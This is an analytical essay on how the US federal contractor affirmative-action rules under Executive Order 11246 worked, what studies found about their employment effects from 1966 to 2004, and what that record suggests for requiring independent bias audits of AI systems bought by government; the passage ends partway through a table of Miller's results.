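# Federal contractor compliance as a precedent for requiring bias audits of AI systems bought by government

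## How the contractor rules worked and what an AI bias audit would add

Executive Order 11246, signed by President Lyndon B. Johnson on 24 September 1965, barred US federal contractors and their subcontractors from discriminating against workers and job applicants. The rules under it required larger contractors to measure the makeup of their workforces by race and sex, plan how to correct shortfalls, and open their records to inspectors. The Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP), part of the Labor Department, enforced the order until President Donald Trump revoked it on 21 January 2025. By OFCCP's count, federal contractors employ about one-fifth of the US labor force.

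Public agencies now buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems that help them judge benefit claims, identify suspected fraud and direct police work. Some legal scholars and civil rights groups want agencies to require bias audits, in which someone independent of the developer and the user tests whether a system's outcomes or errors differ between groups of people. The order looks like a precedent because for almost sixty years it used federal purchasing to make companies measure inequality and respond to what they found. Its value as a precedent depends partly on what it required, which was more than people tend to assume in some respects and less in others.

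### How a purchase carries a social duty

The White House's *Executive Order 11246* (1965) required agencies to include a standard clause of seven promises in their contracts unless the Labor Department had granted an exemption. The contractor promised not to discriminate and to take "affirmative action", meaning active steps toward equal opportunity. It also promised to supply reports and let investigators see its books. It accepted that the government could cancel the contract and bar it from future ones if it broke these terms. The last promise, a flow-down, required the contractor to put the same clause into its own subcontracts, so the duty reached firms that had never dealt with a federal official.

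No company had to sign a federal contract. The method appeals to presidents because they can set terms for sellers without asking Congress for a law that binds every employer. The terms still need some legal authority. *The White House*, a survey of presidential powers over AI by the think tank Center for American Progress, cites the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act, which lets a president set policies for economical and efficient purchasing. Courts in the 1970s accepted that statute as a basis for antidiscrimination terms, but they have been less receptive since. Challengers won injunctions against two contractor rules of the Biden administration, one on vaccination and one on the minimum wage.

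Executive Order 11246 has been revoked, but the government still imposes duties on contractors through contract clauses. In March 2026 Trump signed a new order against what it calls discriminatory diversity programs at contractors. The civil rights law organization LDF (2026) reports that the council in charge of federal purchasing rules told agencies to put the order's terms into new contracts of $15,000 or more from 27 April, and into existing ones by 24 July. Goldstein (2026), in *Executive Order 11246 Redux*, compares the two orders and notes that the new one leaves out sex discrimination and spreads enforcement over many agencies. A president can therefore impose a duty quickly through a contract clause, and a later president can replace it about as quickly.

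Supporters of purchasing rules also hope that the effects spread beyond government contracts. Coglianese and Lampmann (2021), in *Contracting for Algorithmic Accountability*, cite research on California cities that required public construction to meet LEED, a voluntary energy-efficiency standard. More private builders met the standard too, both in those cities and in neighboring towns. This is weak evidence about hiring, but it may apply better to software, because a vendor that has fixed a biased product for one government customer can sell the fixed version to everyone, while a contractor that has changed whom it hires has nothing to resell.

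### Who had to do what

Almost every contractor had to avoid discrimination, file reports and keep records. McGuireWoods' *Employee Affirmative Action 101*, a law firm's guide for employers, separates the "basic threshold" for these duties from a higher threshold, at which contractors also had to write an affirmative action plan each year. In the plan, a contractor compared its workforce with the available labor and set goals where the workforce fell short.

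A supplier of goods or services had to write a plan if it had at least 50 employees and a contract of at least $50,000. According to OFCCP's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026), the Labor Department set the $50,000 figure in 1968 and never adjusted it for inflation. Consumer prices have risen roughly ninefold since, so the rule gradually covered contracts that were smaller in real terms, though no official decided that it should. Comparisons between contractors of the 1970s and those of the 2000s therefore involve groups defined by different real thresholds.

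The duty applied to the whole company. A contractor had to write a plan for each of its establishments, including those that did no federal work, unless the Labor Department exempted a facility as separate. Even a modest contract could therefore bring many workplaces under the rules, which is one reason economists found contractor status worth studying.

The 1965 order covered race, creed, color and national origin. Johnson added sex in October 1967. Some later studies misdate that amendment, and the error matters because a change in women's employment at contractors before the amendment cannot be an effect of the order. President Barack Obama added sexual orientation and gender identity in 2014.

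Construction firms with contracts above $10,000 followed different rules, under which the government set their targets. The target for women was 6.9% of the hours worked in each trade. It dated from 1978, was never revised, and applied whether or not a firm had a shortfall. Suppliers and service firms had to calculate their own benchmarks every year. The weaknesses of both approaches also apply to AI tests. A fixed target becomes outdated, while letting firms calculate their own makes the result depend on the honesty and skill of whoever does the calculation.

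### The yearly cycle

OFCCP's *Government Contractors, Affirmative Action Requirements* (2000) set out the last major version of the plan rules. The contractor first sorted its jobs into "job groups" with similar content, pay and opportunities, then calculated the percentage of women and of minorities in each group.

How a contractor grouped its jobs could determine whether a shortfall appeared. OFCCP gave the example of a firm with 300 professionals, a third of them women, where women made up 30% of the qualified people available. As a single group, the professionals showed no shortfall. But women were only 20% of the financial analysts, against 32% of those available, and 20% of the electrical engineers, against 28%. The combined figure hid both gaps because it included a large number of women in human resources. OFCCP still let firms with fewer than 150 employees use the broad categories,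 to spare them paperwork.

The contractor next estimated availability, the percentage of women or minorities among the people qualified and reachable for a group of jobs. In 2000 OFCCP cut the number of factors contractors had to consider from eight to two. One was the share of women or minorities among people with the right skills in the area where the firm could reasonably recruit. The other was their share among employees whom the firm could promote, transfer or train for the job. If a firm drew its engineering managers from two teams of 100 project leaders, with 25 women in one and 20 in the other, the availability of women within the firm was 45 out of 200, or 22.5%. If a job group included several job titles, the contractor averaged their availability figures, weighting each title by its number of employees.

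If the share employed fell short of the share available, the contractor set a placement goal, which was a percentage of the coming year's placements at least equal to the share available. It then had to make "good faith efforts" to meet the goal and could not simply repeat procedures that had already failed. The rules forbade quotas and forbade using a goal as a reason to prefer any individual by race or sex. No contractor could face a penalty merely for missing a goal.

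People disagree about how that worked in practice. OFCCP described the goals as a management tool in 2000, but while abolishing them in 2026 it wrote that contractors "effectively" had to aim for a workforce that matched availability. Both descriptions fit the text of the regulation. A firm that must report a gap to its inspector each year will feel some pressure to close it, regardless of the regulation's wording on quotas.

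Contractors kept personnel records for two years, or one year if they were small, and had to be able to identify the sex and race of each employee and, where possible, each applicant. OFCCP might never review a contractor, but if it did, the contractor had 30 days to hand over its plan and supporting data. If the office found a violation, it normally issued a notice giving the firm 30 days to answer, and used that time to seek a settlement. An unsettled case went before an administrative law judge in the Labor Department, who recommended a decision to a review board.

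A contractor that broke the rules could have to give victims back pay, lose its contract, or be debarred, which means banned from receiving further contracts. A firm was entitled to a hearing before debarment, and the ban could last until the firm satisfied the Labor Department that it had changed its practices. OFCCP's power to seek back pay rested on regulations, because the order's list of sanctions does not mention it.

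### What a shortfall can show

For example, a job group of 200 people might include 20 women (10%) when women are 18% of those available. If the firm had drawn the group at random from the available pool, it would include about 36 women, so it is short by about 16.

OFCCP accepted four tests for whether that was enough to require a goal, and let the contractor choose which to use. The table applies each test to this job group and to a group a tenth of the size with the same percentages.

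| Test for a shortfall | 200 employees, 20 women | 20 employees, 2 women |
|---|---|---|
| Any difference from availability | Yes | Yes |
| Short by at least one person | Yes, by 16 | Yes, by 1.6 |
| Below 80% of availability | Yes, at 56% | Yes, at 56% |
| More than two standard deviations below | Yes, at 2.9 | No, at 0.9 |

The last row uses the usual formula for random draws. With 200 people, the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.18 × 0.82), or about 5.4 women, and a gap of 16 is 2.9 times that. With 20 people, the gap is well within what chance produces. A small contractor could therefore avoid a goal by choosing the statistical test. In 2000, women's organizations asked OFCCP to make everyone use the "any difference" test, partly because similar workplaces were facing different standards, but OFCCP continued to let contractors choose.

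For the group of 200, the goal would be at least 18% of new placements. Meeting that goal changes the workforce slowly. Suppose the firm replaces 20 people a year, men and women leave at the same rate, and the firm exactly meets its goal. In the first year it loses 2 women and gains 3.6 on average, so the share of women rises from 10% to 10.8%. Each year closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so closing half of it takes between six and seven years. Researchers studying a firm two or three years after its first contract should therefore expect a change of one or two percentage points, even if the plan is working perfectly.

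No one can tell from the shortfall alone what caused it. The firm may be rejecting qualified women, or it may have stopped doing so ten years ago and still employ the people it hired before then. The 18% figure may also be wrong, since a slightly different recruitment area can change it considerably. Under the rules, a goal was therefore neither a finding nor an admission of discrimination. Meeting the benchmark does not prove fairness either, because availability counts only people who already have the skills and leaves out anyone whom discrimination kept from acquiring them.

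### What an impact ratio can show

A second measure applies to a selection procedure rather than the workforce it produces. Suppose a screening tool passes 30% of applicants from one group and 40% from another. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, here 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. Under a common rule of thumb, a ratio below four-fifths is a warning sign. The lower group would need a pass rate of 32% to reach four-fifths.

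The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Labor Department, the Justice Department and two other federal agencies adopted in 1978. An employer whose test had an adverse impact on women or minorities had to validate the test by producing evidence that it measures something the job requires. The guidelines cover employers in general, and OFCCP's 2026 rule removes only the agency's own copy of them.

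OFCCP had already applied this approach to AI. Epstein Becker Green's *OFCCP Issues Workplace AI Guidance for Federal Contractors and Subcontractors* describes a 2024 guide on contractors' use of AI in employment. Contractors had to treat an AI hiring tool like any other selection test and, as the Center for American Progress points out, could not shift responsibility to the tool's vendor. In their last year, the contractor rules therefore covered AI systems, but only those that contractors used on their own applicants.

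The ratio of 0.75, from pass rates of 30% and 40%, is easy to calculate, but it can mislead because it doesn't account for sample size. With 100 applicants in each group, the ten-point gap is about 1.5 standard errors and could well be luck. With 1,000 in each, it is 4.7 standard errors, and luck is no longer a serious explanation. The four-fifths test can also miss a gap that chance would rarely produce, such as pass rates of 34% and 40% with 1,000 applicants in each group, which pass the test with a ratio of 0.85.

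The result also depends on which outcome the tester counts. Suppose a fraud detector flags 1% of benefit claimants in one group and 4% in another. People in the second group are four times as likely to have their payments held up, but the impact ratio calculated from the shares cleared (99% and 96%) is 0.97, which is close to parity. A rule of thumb built for hiring, where the outcome that matters is being chosen, can miss this disparity.

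The impact ratio also doesn't measure mistakes. Suppose two groups each contain 100 applicants, 50 of them qualified, and a tool passes 40 from each group. The impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if 38 of the 40 passed in the first group are qualified and only 25 of the 40 in the second, the tool has rejected 24% of the qualified people in the first group and 50% in the second. The definition of a bias audit therefore has to include errors as well as outcomes. To measure errors, an auditor needs to know who was in fact qualified, eligible, or innocent, which is often the hardest information to get.

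### What the audit would add

The proposal under study would bar public agencies from buying any AI system that affects people's rights or benefits unless the system has undergone independent fairness testing. It would cover a system that scores benefit claims, but not an email filter.

The largest addition to the contractor rules would be an independent tester. Contractors did their own calculations, and OFCCP checked only some of them, afterwards. The audit would also come before the purchase and examine the product instead of the company that makes it. The order would not have covered a biased system sold by a vendor with an exemplary workforce.

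The proposal requires a test but does not yet specify what result should stop a sale. One option is to follow the contractor rules, under which a bad number did not end the contract but obliged the contractor to explain and correct the problem. The proposal also leaves open how often to test. A contractor's plan lapsed after a year, but a vendor may alter an AI system many times after the sale, so a single test before purchase would soon be out of date. Coglianese and Lampmann suggest audits every year or every six months. They also warn that vendors may treat audits as a formality, and that auditors have an incentive to please whoever pays them.

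Contractors had to know the race and sex of their employees, but a software vendor usually has no such records for the people its system will assess. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* warns that government data on race are inconsistent, and that companies can manipulate racial categories during procurement to obscure discrimination. A purchasing rule also would not cover systems that agencies build themselves, which made up about half of the federal AI applications in use in 2020, according to a survey that year.

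### Who has drawn the parallel

The closest published proposal to this one is in Rubenstein's *Federal Procurement of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Before awarding a contract, federal officials must decide whether the bidder is "responsible", and part of that decision is unrelated to the quality of the goods. For example, Rubenstein notes that officials had to disqualify a firm that did not comply with federal equal employment requirements. Rubenstein argues that ethical standards for AI could become a similar condition, and that a vendor that refused to allow independent audits should lose the contract. One reason for using independent auditors is that the government may lack the skill to do the testing itself.

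Rubenstein's report asks for less than the proposal here, since the vendor would have to permit an audit but not complete one before the sale. It calls a certification scheme premature because fixed fairness metrics could protect established firms and stifle new ones. To the objection that extra conditions will drive innovative vendors away, it replies that industry and government both want trustworthy AI and that big technology companies already employ teams to work on it. That reply offers little reassurance about a ten-person firm bidding for a county contract. The law-review version, *Acquiring Ethical AI* (2021), argues more broadly that procurement can check government use of AI in ways other areas of law miss.

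Others have approached the idea indirectly. Issues in Science and Technology's *To Ensure More Trustworthy AI, Use an Old Government Tool* makes the general case for using federal purchasing, and lists regular independent audits among the usual demands of academics and advocacy groups. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (March 2026), signed by a coalition that includes the American Civil Liberties Union, asked the government's central purchasing agency to require third-party civil rights audits as a condition of contract, but did not mention the order.

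*Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) argues that courts should judge race-conscious algorithms by the case law on affirmative action in government contracting, which requires a government to show a "strong basis in evidence" for its remedy. That standard gives an agency an incentive to find out how much bias it is responsible for. The paper addresses what the Constitution allows an agency to do about bias, but it does not examine whether contractor rules ever made companies less biased.

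Nobody seems to have argued in print that the order's record is a reason to require bias audits of AI bought by government. The argument therefore still has to be tested, starting with its factual claim that, from the 1960s on, firms that accepted the contract clause later employed more of the people it was meant to help than firms that did not.

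## Comparisons of contractors with other firms, 1966 to 2003

Firms with federal contracts came to employ slightly more Black workers than comparable firms without them. The difference was clearest in the late 1970s, when contractors gained one or two more Black men per thousand employees over six years than other firms did, and about as many more Black women. In the 1980s the gains stopped and for a time reversed. The studies behind these figures cover tens of thousands of workplaces. Their main weakness is that the government did not award contracts at random.

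### How the comparison works

Almost all of this evidence comes from the EEO-1 report, a form that larger private employers have had to file with the government every year since 1966. In these years, employers reported how many people of each race and sex they employed in nine broad job categories, and whether they were federal contractors. They did not have to report pay, qualifications or rejected applicants.

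Because employment was changing across the whole labor market, economists compare the change at contractors with the change at other firms. *The Impact of Affirmative Action Regulation and Equal Employment Law* (Leonard 1990) gives figures for 1974 and 1980. Black women's share of the workforce rose from 3.0% to 4.5% at contractors and from 4.7% to 5.9% at other firms. Black women made up a smaller share of contractors' workforces in both years, but that share rose by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 1.2 at other firms. The difference of 0.3 points is the raw estimate of the effect of contractor status.

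That estimate is right only if both groups of firms would have changed by the same amount without the order. Contractors and other firms differ in size, industry and location, so researchers use regression to compare contractors with similar firms. The adjusted gaps are usually smaller than the raw ones.

### The first studies, 1966 to 1973

*Measuring the Effect of an Antidiscrimination Program* (Ashenfelter and Heckman, 1974) matched the 1966 and 1970 reports of 40,445 establishments and looked only at men. The contractor program did not require affirmative action for women until 1971, according to *The Federal Attack on Labor Market Discrimination* (Brown, 1981). Over the four years, the number of Black men relative to white men rose 3.3% more at contractors than elsewhere. For a firm that started with 10 Black men for every 100 white men, that is a difference of about 0.33 Black men per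 100 white men.

Ashenfelter and Heckman also projected a long-run gap of 12.9%, assuming that firms were partway through a gradual adjustment. They also assumed that conditions would stay as they were in the late 1960s, but conditions changed.

Ashenfelter and Heckman's result for all-white workforces is more impressive. Among establishments with no Black men in 1966, contractors were about nine percentage points more likely than others to employ at least one by 1970. Ashenfelter and Heckman had expected this, since an inspector can easily notice that a firm employs no Black workers. The order may have had the most effect where the problem was obvious without any calculation.

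*The Estimated Impact of the Antidiscrimination Program Aimed at Federal Contractors* (Goldstein and Smith, 1976) used a larger sample, 74,563 establishments between 1970 and 1972, and found a much smaller effect. *The Effectiveness of Equal Employment Law and Affirmative Action Regulation* (Leonard, 1985), a later survey, converts the early results to yearly rates. It calculates from Goldstein and Smith's results that contractor status raised Black men's share of all jobs by only 0.04 percentage points a year, compared with 0.7 points from Heckman and Wolpin's study of Chicago. Goldstein and Smith also found that the number of Black men fell relative to the number of white men at contractors that inspectors had not reviewed.

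A seventeenfold spread is too wide to attribute to the choice of city or year without further evidence. Brown examined the competing data and methods but could not explain the spread. By Brown's count, only half of the major studies found the intended effect, and those that did could not link it to anything the government's inspectors had done. Leonard reads much the same literature as showing that the program generally worked for Black men. Brown's conclusion is safer for this period because Goldstein and Smith's result supports either reading, depending on whether one compares Black men with all workers or with white men.

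### Larger samples and clearer gains, 1974 to 1980

The best evidence for the order comes from the years after 1974. *Employment and Occupational Advance Under Affirmative Action* (Leonard 1984) matched the 1974 and 1980 reports of 68,690 establishments, together employing more than 16 million people. The regressions adjust for size, growth, industry, region, the proportion of skilled white-collar jobs and whether the establishment belonged to a larger company. They also separate contractors that had undergone a compliance review (an inspection) from those that had not.

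| Group | Extra change in share at contractors, 1974–80 (percentage points) | Further change at contractors with a review |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | +0.11 | +0.32 |
| Black women | +0.14 | +0.15 |
| Other minority men | +0.02 | +0.23 |
| White women | +0.25 | −0.35 |
| White men | −0.61 | −0.32 |

All of these are statistically distinguishable from zero except the 0.02 for other minority men. Reviewed establishments accounted for 17.4% of contractor employment, so the average gain for Black men across all contractors was 0.11 plus 17.4% of 0.32, or about 0.17 points. The same calculation gives about 0.17 for Black women. Contractors in the sample employed roughly 11 million people, so the gain over six years was about 18,000 jobs each for Black men and Black women, if contractor status caused all of it.

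Those jobs matter, but most of the change in these years happened whether or not a firm had a contract. Black women's share rose by 1.2 percentage points at firms that did not have to write an affirmative action plan. Those firms were still subject to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans job discrimination by employers generally. Leonard thinks lawsuits under Title VII did much to open jobs to Black workers.

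The size of the effect also depends on how one measures it. The 0.14 points for Black women equal 3.6% of their starting share at contractors. When Leonard instead compares each group's employment growth at the same establishments, contractors are ahead by 12.3% for Black women and 3.8% for Black men. Leonard warns that the estimates for women vary with the specification. Both measures show gains for Black workers, but the two estimates for Black women differ by a factor of about three.

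Black men's employment grew faster at contractors than at other firms, and the gap was larger when firms were expanding. Leonard estimates that the difference over the six years was 5.6% with total employment flat and 7.4% with total employment up 15%. This fits how placement goals worked, since a firm with few openings had few chances to meet them.

### Better jobs or only more jobs

Up to 1973, the studies found that the additional workers contractors hired mostly stayed in low-level jobs, which limited the success of the increased hiring. Ashenfelter and Heckman found that Black men at contractors moved toward semi-skilled factory work and, relative to white men, away from service, professional and managerial jobs. The study's overall index of occupational position barely changed.

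Leonard shows algebraically that an index like this can fail to show progress. Suppose a firm has 100 managers, 2 of them Black, and 100 laborers, 8 of them Black, so a fifth of its Black employees are managers. If the number of Black managers rises to 3 and the number of Black laborers to 17, Black workers have gained in both jobs, but only 15% of them are managers, and the index falls. One would therefore expect a flat index in the late 1960s if contractors were mostly recruiting at the entry level.

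Leonard also found movement into better-paid occupations from 1974 to 1980. The test used a smaller sample, 13,936 establishments that employed at least one person from every group, and an index that values each occupation at men's average earnings in 1969. Black men's index rose by about $121 a year more at contractors than at other firms, on an average of $8,152. White men's index also rose by $51 more at contractors, so Black men's gain relative to white men was only about 1%.

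The percentage changes were larger in some individual occupations. Contractor status raised Black men's share of managerial jobs by 8% of its 1974 level, of sales jobs by 14% and of skilled craft jobs by 5%. It hardly affected their share of semi-skilled factory jobs and slightly lowered their share of laboring jobs. But only 3% of Black men in the sample were managers in 1974, compared with 42% in semi-skilled factory work, so the largest percentage gains went to a small number of people. Black women gained in most occupations but lost ground in technical and craft work. White women's results were mixed and often negative.

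Some of these gains may reflect relabeled jobs. The economists James Smith and Finis Welch argued that contractors had an incentive to reclassify jobs held by Black workers and women into higher categories. Leonard replies that relabeling alone would have reduced Black employment in the lower categories, which generally did not happen. He adds that in cities and industries where contractors' share of the workforce was one standard deviation higher, wages were 8% higher for nonwhite men and 6% higher for white men.

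The wage evidence is weaker than it looks. Leonard reports that similar wage differences already existed in 1969 and 1973, when the employment studies found no occupational advance. He concedes that something other than the order may have raised nonwhite men's pay where contractors were concentrated. Some upgrading probably took place in the late 1970s, but no one can say how much of it was job relabeling.

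### The reversal after 1980

Leonard found that this pattern did not last, and that between 1980 and 1984 both Black men's and Black women's employment grew more slowly at contractors than at other firms. Before 1980, if an establishment's total workforce grew by 10%, its Black male workforce could be expected to grow by 17% at a contractor and 12% at a non-contractor. After 1980, the figures were 10% and 11%.

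Leonard blames the weaker enforcement of the Reagan years, when the government cut OFCCP's staff and budget. The timing fits, but a severe recession and a decline in manufacturing, where many contractors operated, happened at the same time. If Leonard is right, the reversal is also evidence against what supporters had hoped, which was that employers who were made to hire Black workers would lose their prejudices and keep hiring them. Leonard writes that contractors seemed to be returning to their earlier path.

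### Three decades of firms

Economists could not get the EEO-1 data for research again until decades later. Kurtulus (2015), in *The Impact of Affirmative Action on the Employment of Minorities and Women*, then followed 123,511 firms through 1973 and every year from 1978 to 2003. Because about 8% of non-contractors became contractors in a given year and about 10% of contractors stopped, Kurtulus could compare a firm with itself. The equation, estimated separately for each group of workers, is:

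share of group in firm *i*, year *t* = α × Fed*ᵢₜ* + β × X*ᵢₜ* + θ*ᵢ* + λ*ₜ* + (industry × year) + (region × year) + ε*ᵢₜ*

Fed is 1 in years when the firm is a contractor and 0 in other years, so α is the effect of being a contractor. X covers the firm's size, whether it has several establishments, and its proportion of skilled white-collar jobs. θ is a "fixed effect", a constant for each firm that absorbs its unchanging characteristics, such as a location in a mostly white town. λ absorbs nationwide changes in each year, the next two terms absorb changes particular to an industry or region, and ε is what remains unexplained.

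A second version of the equation estimates a separate α for each year. The table gives the average effect and four of the yearly effects, in percentage points.

| Group | Average, 1973–2003 | 1973 | 1983 | 1993 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.041 | +0.050 | +0.242 | +0.019 | −0.091 |
| Black men | +0.040 | +0.191 | +0.071 | −0.022 | +0.057 |
| Native American women | +0.008 | −0.077 | +0.012 | +0.021 | +0.019 |
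| Native American men | +0.014 | −0.086 | −0.006 | +0.022 | +0.042 |
| Hispanic women | −0.018 | +0.068 | +0.081 | +0.031 | −0.211 |
| Hispanic men | −0.058 | +0.237 | +0.018 | −0.020 | −0.300 |
| Asian women | +0.009 | −0.039 | −0.007 | +0.005 | +0.051 |
| Asian men | −0.003 | −0.197 | −0.105 | +0.036 | +0.093 |
| White women | −0.122 | −1.569 | −0.377 | +0.091 | +0.181 |
| White men | +0.090 | +1.421 | +0.070 | −0.183 | +0.157 |

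The average effects of becoming a contractor were tiny. Black women made up 4.706% of employees in 1973, and becoming a contractor raised their share at a firm by 0.041 percentage points. This is less than 1% of the 1973 share, or one additional Black woman for about every 2,400 employees. Black women's share at large firms rose by 1.1 points over the three decades, more than 25 times as much, so it is hard to accept Kurtulus's description of the gains as a substantial contribution to the growth of minority employment. Hispanic and Asian workers show no clear average gain, and the fall of 0.058 points for Hispanic men is statistically significant.

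The figures in the yearly columns vary more, but they are easy to misread. In the raw data, Black women made up 4.5% of employees at contractors and 6.1% elsewhere, so a positive figure does not mean that contractors employed a larger share of Black women that year. Because the equation removes each firm's own average, changes along a row are more informative than any single figure in it.

In Kurtulus's figures, Black women's relative position at contractors improved by about 0.19 points between 1973 and 1983. That gain had shrunk to 0.012 points by 1987 and was negative by 2003. The rise up to 1980 was 0.12 points, close to Leonard's 0.14 for nearly the same years, which is reassuring because the two methods differ. The results agree less well on when the decline came. Leonard found that Black women lost ground at contractors between 1980 and 1984, while Kurtulus found that their position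 peaked in 1983 and was still near its 1980 level in 1984.

Kurtulus's data show no upward trend for Black men in the 1970s. Their figure was 0.191 in 1973 and 0.183 in 1981, and it had disappeared by 1985. Because the 1973 estimate is imprecise, these results may be consistent with Leonard's gain of 0.11 points, but they don't confirm it.

The average effect for white women is negative, a fall of 0.122 points. Kurtulus suggests that firms with few openings preferred to hire Black women, who counted toward two goals. Yet white women's relative position at contractors improved by 1.2 points between 1973 and 1983, far more than any other group's. The average misses this improvement because it describes firms' levels while under contract, including the early years when those levels were very low. The fall alone therefore doesn't prove that the order hurt white women.

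### Why skilled jobs follow a different timetable

*Affirmative Action and the Occupational Advancement of Minorities and Women During 1973-2003* (Kurtulus, 2012), an earlier paper by the same economist, covers management, professional and technical jobs. Over the three decades, minorities and women increased their share of these jobs more at contractors than at other firms. The gains came mainly before and early in the Reagan presidency, and in the decade after the Glass Ceiling Act of 1991, which set up a federal commission on barriers to promotion.

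The first period matches the employment figures, but the second does not, since Black and Hispanic women were losing ground in overall employment at contractors during the 1990s. Both findings can be true because one paper measures overall employment and the other measures skilled jobs. Promoting a Black clerk to manager raises the Black share of a firm's managers but not of its whole workforce. If the firm also cuts clerical or service jobs, in which many Black and Hispanic women worked, their share of all its jobs can fall while their share of its skilled jobs rises.

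White women may account for some of the second wave too. Their overall position at contractors was improving in the late 1990s, and a combined category of minorities and women includes them. Political attention after 1991 also focused on promotion to senior jobs rather than on hiring in general. These explanations are plausible, but a rise that follows a law by a few years is weak evidence that the law caused it.

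Kurtulus's 2012 results show that white men's representation also grew at contractors, but only in managerial occupations. The gains for minorities and women therefore most likely came more in professional and technical work than in management.

### What the comparison cannot settle

Firms choose whether to bid for government work, and they may change in other ways when they start bidding. A company that hires its first personnel director, for example, might begin recruiting more widely and bidding for contracts in the same year. A fixed effect removes only what stays constant about a firm, so the estimated effect of the contract would include the effect of the director's work.

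Kurtulus replies that contracting officials choose on price and technical merit and don't ask bidders about race or sex. That rules out favoritism toward diverse firms, but not the explanation involving the personnel director. Kurtulus also compares estimates from before and after the first contract year. For Black women, the estimated effect is 0.023 points two years before that year, 0.027 one year before, 0.059 one year after and 0.069 three years after. The two early figures are statistically indistinguishable from zero, which Kurtulus takes as a sign that the hiring followed the contract. But they are almost half the size of the later ones, and an effect this small is hard to separate from a trend that was already under way. For Black men, no single year before or after the contract shows a clear effect.

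The same figures leave it unclear how long the gains lasted. Black women's gain disappears from the fourth year of a contract onward, yet firms that had lost their contracts still employed more Black women than the equation predicts, by 0.074 points in the first year after the loss and 0.064 in the second. If the gains outlasted the contract, the main equation understates them, because it treats former contractors as unaffected by the order. Allowing for those two years raises the estimate for Black women from 0.041 to 0.058 points. Later research on workplaces that enter and leave contracting tried to correct this flaw.

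Comparisons can also overstate gains in Black employment when workers change employers. For example, a contractor and another firm might each have 1,000 employees, 100 of them Black. If five Black workers move to the contractor and five white workers move the other way, the contractor becomes 10.5% Black and the other firm 9.5%. The comparison then shows a gap of one percentage point, though the number of Black people with jobs has not changed. Ashenfelter and Heckman recognized this in 1974 and concluded that their method could not measure the order's effect on Black workers as a whole. They added that workers would normally move only for better pay, so even moves between firms with no overall job gains suggest some benefit.

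Other errors make the order's effect look smaller than it was. Ashenfelter and Heckman learned after their first draft that many firms listed as non-contractors were contractors, often because one plant did government work and another filed the form. In Leonard's sample, 27% of the 1974 non-contractors appeared as contractors by 1980. Firms hoping for a contract may also have changed their hiring in advance. In all these cases, the comparison group includes firms the order had already influenced, which narrows the measured gap.

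A contract also brings work, which leads firms to hire. Leonard found that for each 1% an establishment grew, its employment of Black men grew by 1.22%, whether or not it was a contractor. A firm that expands because of a contract would therefore add Black workers faster than white ones even without an affirmative action plan. Leonard adjusts for growth and reports that the two kinds of establishment grew at similar rates, so growth probably explains little of the gain in the 1970s. Changes in the kind of work are harder to adjust for. Kurtulus attributes white men's gains at contractors to the extra managers that a government contract requires. If so, a contract can also change other groups' shares for reasons unrelated to equal opportunity.

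The hardest problem in applying these comparisons to AI audits is that contractors took on counting, goals, inspections and the threat of penalties all at once, so a comparison with other firms measures only their combined effect. The closest evidence on counting and goal-setting alone comes from establishments that inspectors reviewed more than once in the 1970s. Leonard compared the goals they set with what they did a year later. The establishments fell far short of their goals, but those that promised more did hire more, and a firm's goal predicted its later workforce better than its own history did. Most of the individual enforcement steps, such as progress reports and formal warnings, had no clear effect. The finding on goals mildly supports the idea that making a company write down a number changes its behavior. But a company that already intends to hire more women would both set a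 higher goal and hire more women, even if the goal itself had no effect.

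## Studies of workplaces entering and leaving contractor status

Kurtulus's main comparison counted a firm that had just lost its last contract as a non-contractor, as if the order had never affected it. Two later studies avoid this problem by following workplaces from before their first contract to after it, but their results conflict. *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller, 2017) covers 1978 to 2004 and finds that the Black share of a workplace's employees rose by almost one percentage point in the five years after its first contract, and kept rising after the contracts ended. *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* (Amano-Patiño, Aramburu and Contractor, 2022) covers 2001 to 2014 and finds no significant effect.

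### How an event study works

Both projects use an event study, which counts time from an event rather than by the calendar. Suppose one factory signs its first federal contract in 1985 and another in 1995. The researcher calls both years "year 0" and compares each factory with itself in year −1. If the Black share of workers at these factories averages 12.0% in year −1 and 13.5% in year 5, it has risen by 1.5 percentage points. If the share at similar workplaces without contracts rose by 0.6 points over the same calendar years, the estimated effect after five years is 0.9 points.

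Kurtulus's main equation had a single number for the effect of being a contractor. An event study has one for each year before and after the event:

Black share at workplace *i*, year *t* = α*ᵢ* + λ*ₜ* + γ × size*ᵢₜ* + Σ*ⱼ* θ*ⱼ* × D*ʲᵢₜ* + ε*ᵢₜ*

D*ʲ* is 1 when year *t* falls *j* years after the workplace's first contract and 0 otherwise, so θ₅ is the effect five years after that contract. α controls for whatever is constant about the workplace, and λ controls for what happened across its region that year.

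If the estimates for the years before the contract slope upward, the firms were already hiring more Black workers, and the increase can't be attributed to the contract. Estimates that stay flat and then start rising in year 0 are much better evidence than a before-and-after comparison. They still can't rule out another cause that arrives in the same year as the contract, such as a new personnel director.

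### Growth that continued after the contracts ended

Miller used the same EEO-1 forms as the earlier studies, for metropolitan areas where Black people made up at least 5% of working-age residents. The main sample is 36,030 workplaces that became contractors and later stopped, half of them in retail. The comparison group is 161,703 workplaces that never reported a contract. The two groups started with similar average Black shares of their workforces, 13.5% and 14.3%.

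Before their first contract, the Black share of employees at future contractors followed the same path as at other workplaces. After the first contract, the share rose by about 0.18 percentage points a year and was 0.88 points higher by year 5 (Miller's summary gives 0.8). That is one or two more Black employees at the sample's average workplace, which had 170 employees. The result was almost the same within each type of job, so the increase did not come simply from government contracts changing the kind of work firms do.

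Miller then ran a second event study around the year a workplace stopped being a contractor. The table gives the yearly change in the Black share relative to non-contractors, in percentage points. The figures for different kinds of firm come from the online appendix to Miller's *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*.

| Workplaces | Before first contract | After first contract | Before leaving | After leaving |
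|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 36,030 | −0.01 | +0.18 | +0.32 | +0.17 |
| In firms with several sites | −0.02 | +0.18 | +0.31 | +0.18 |
| In firms with one site | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.02 |

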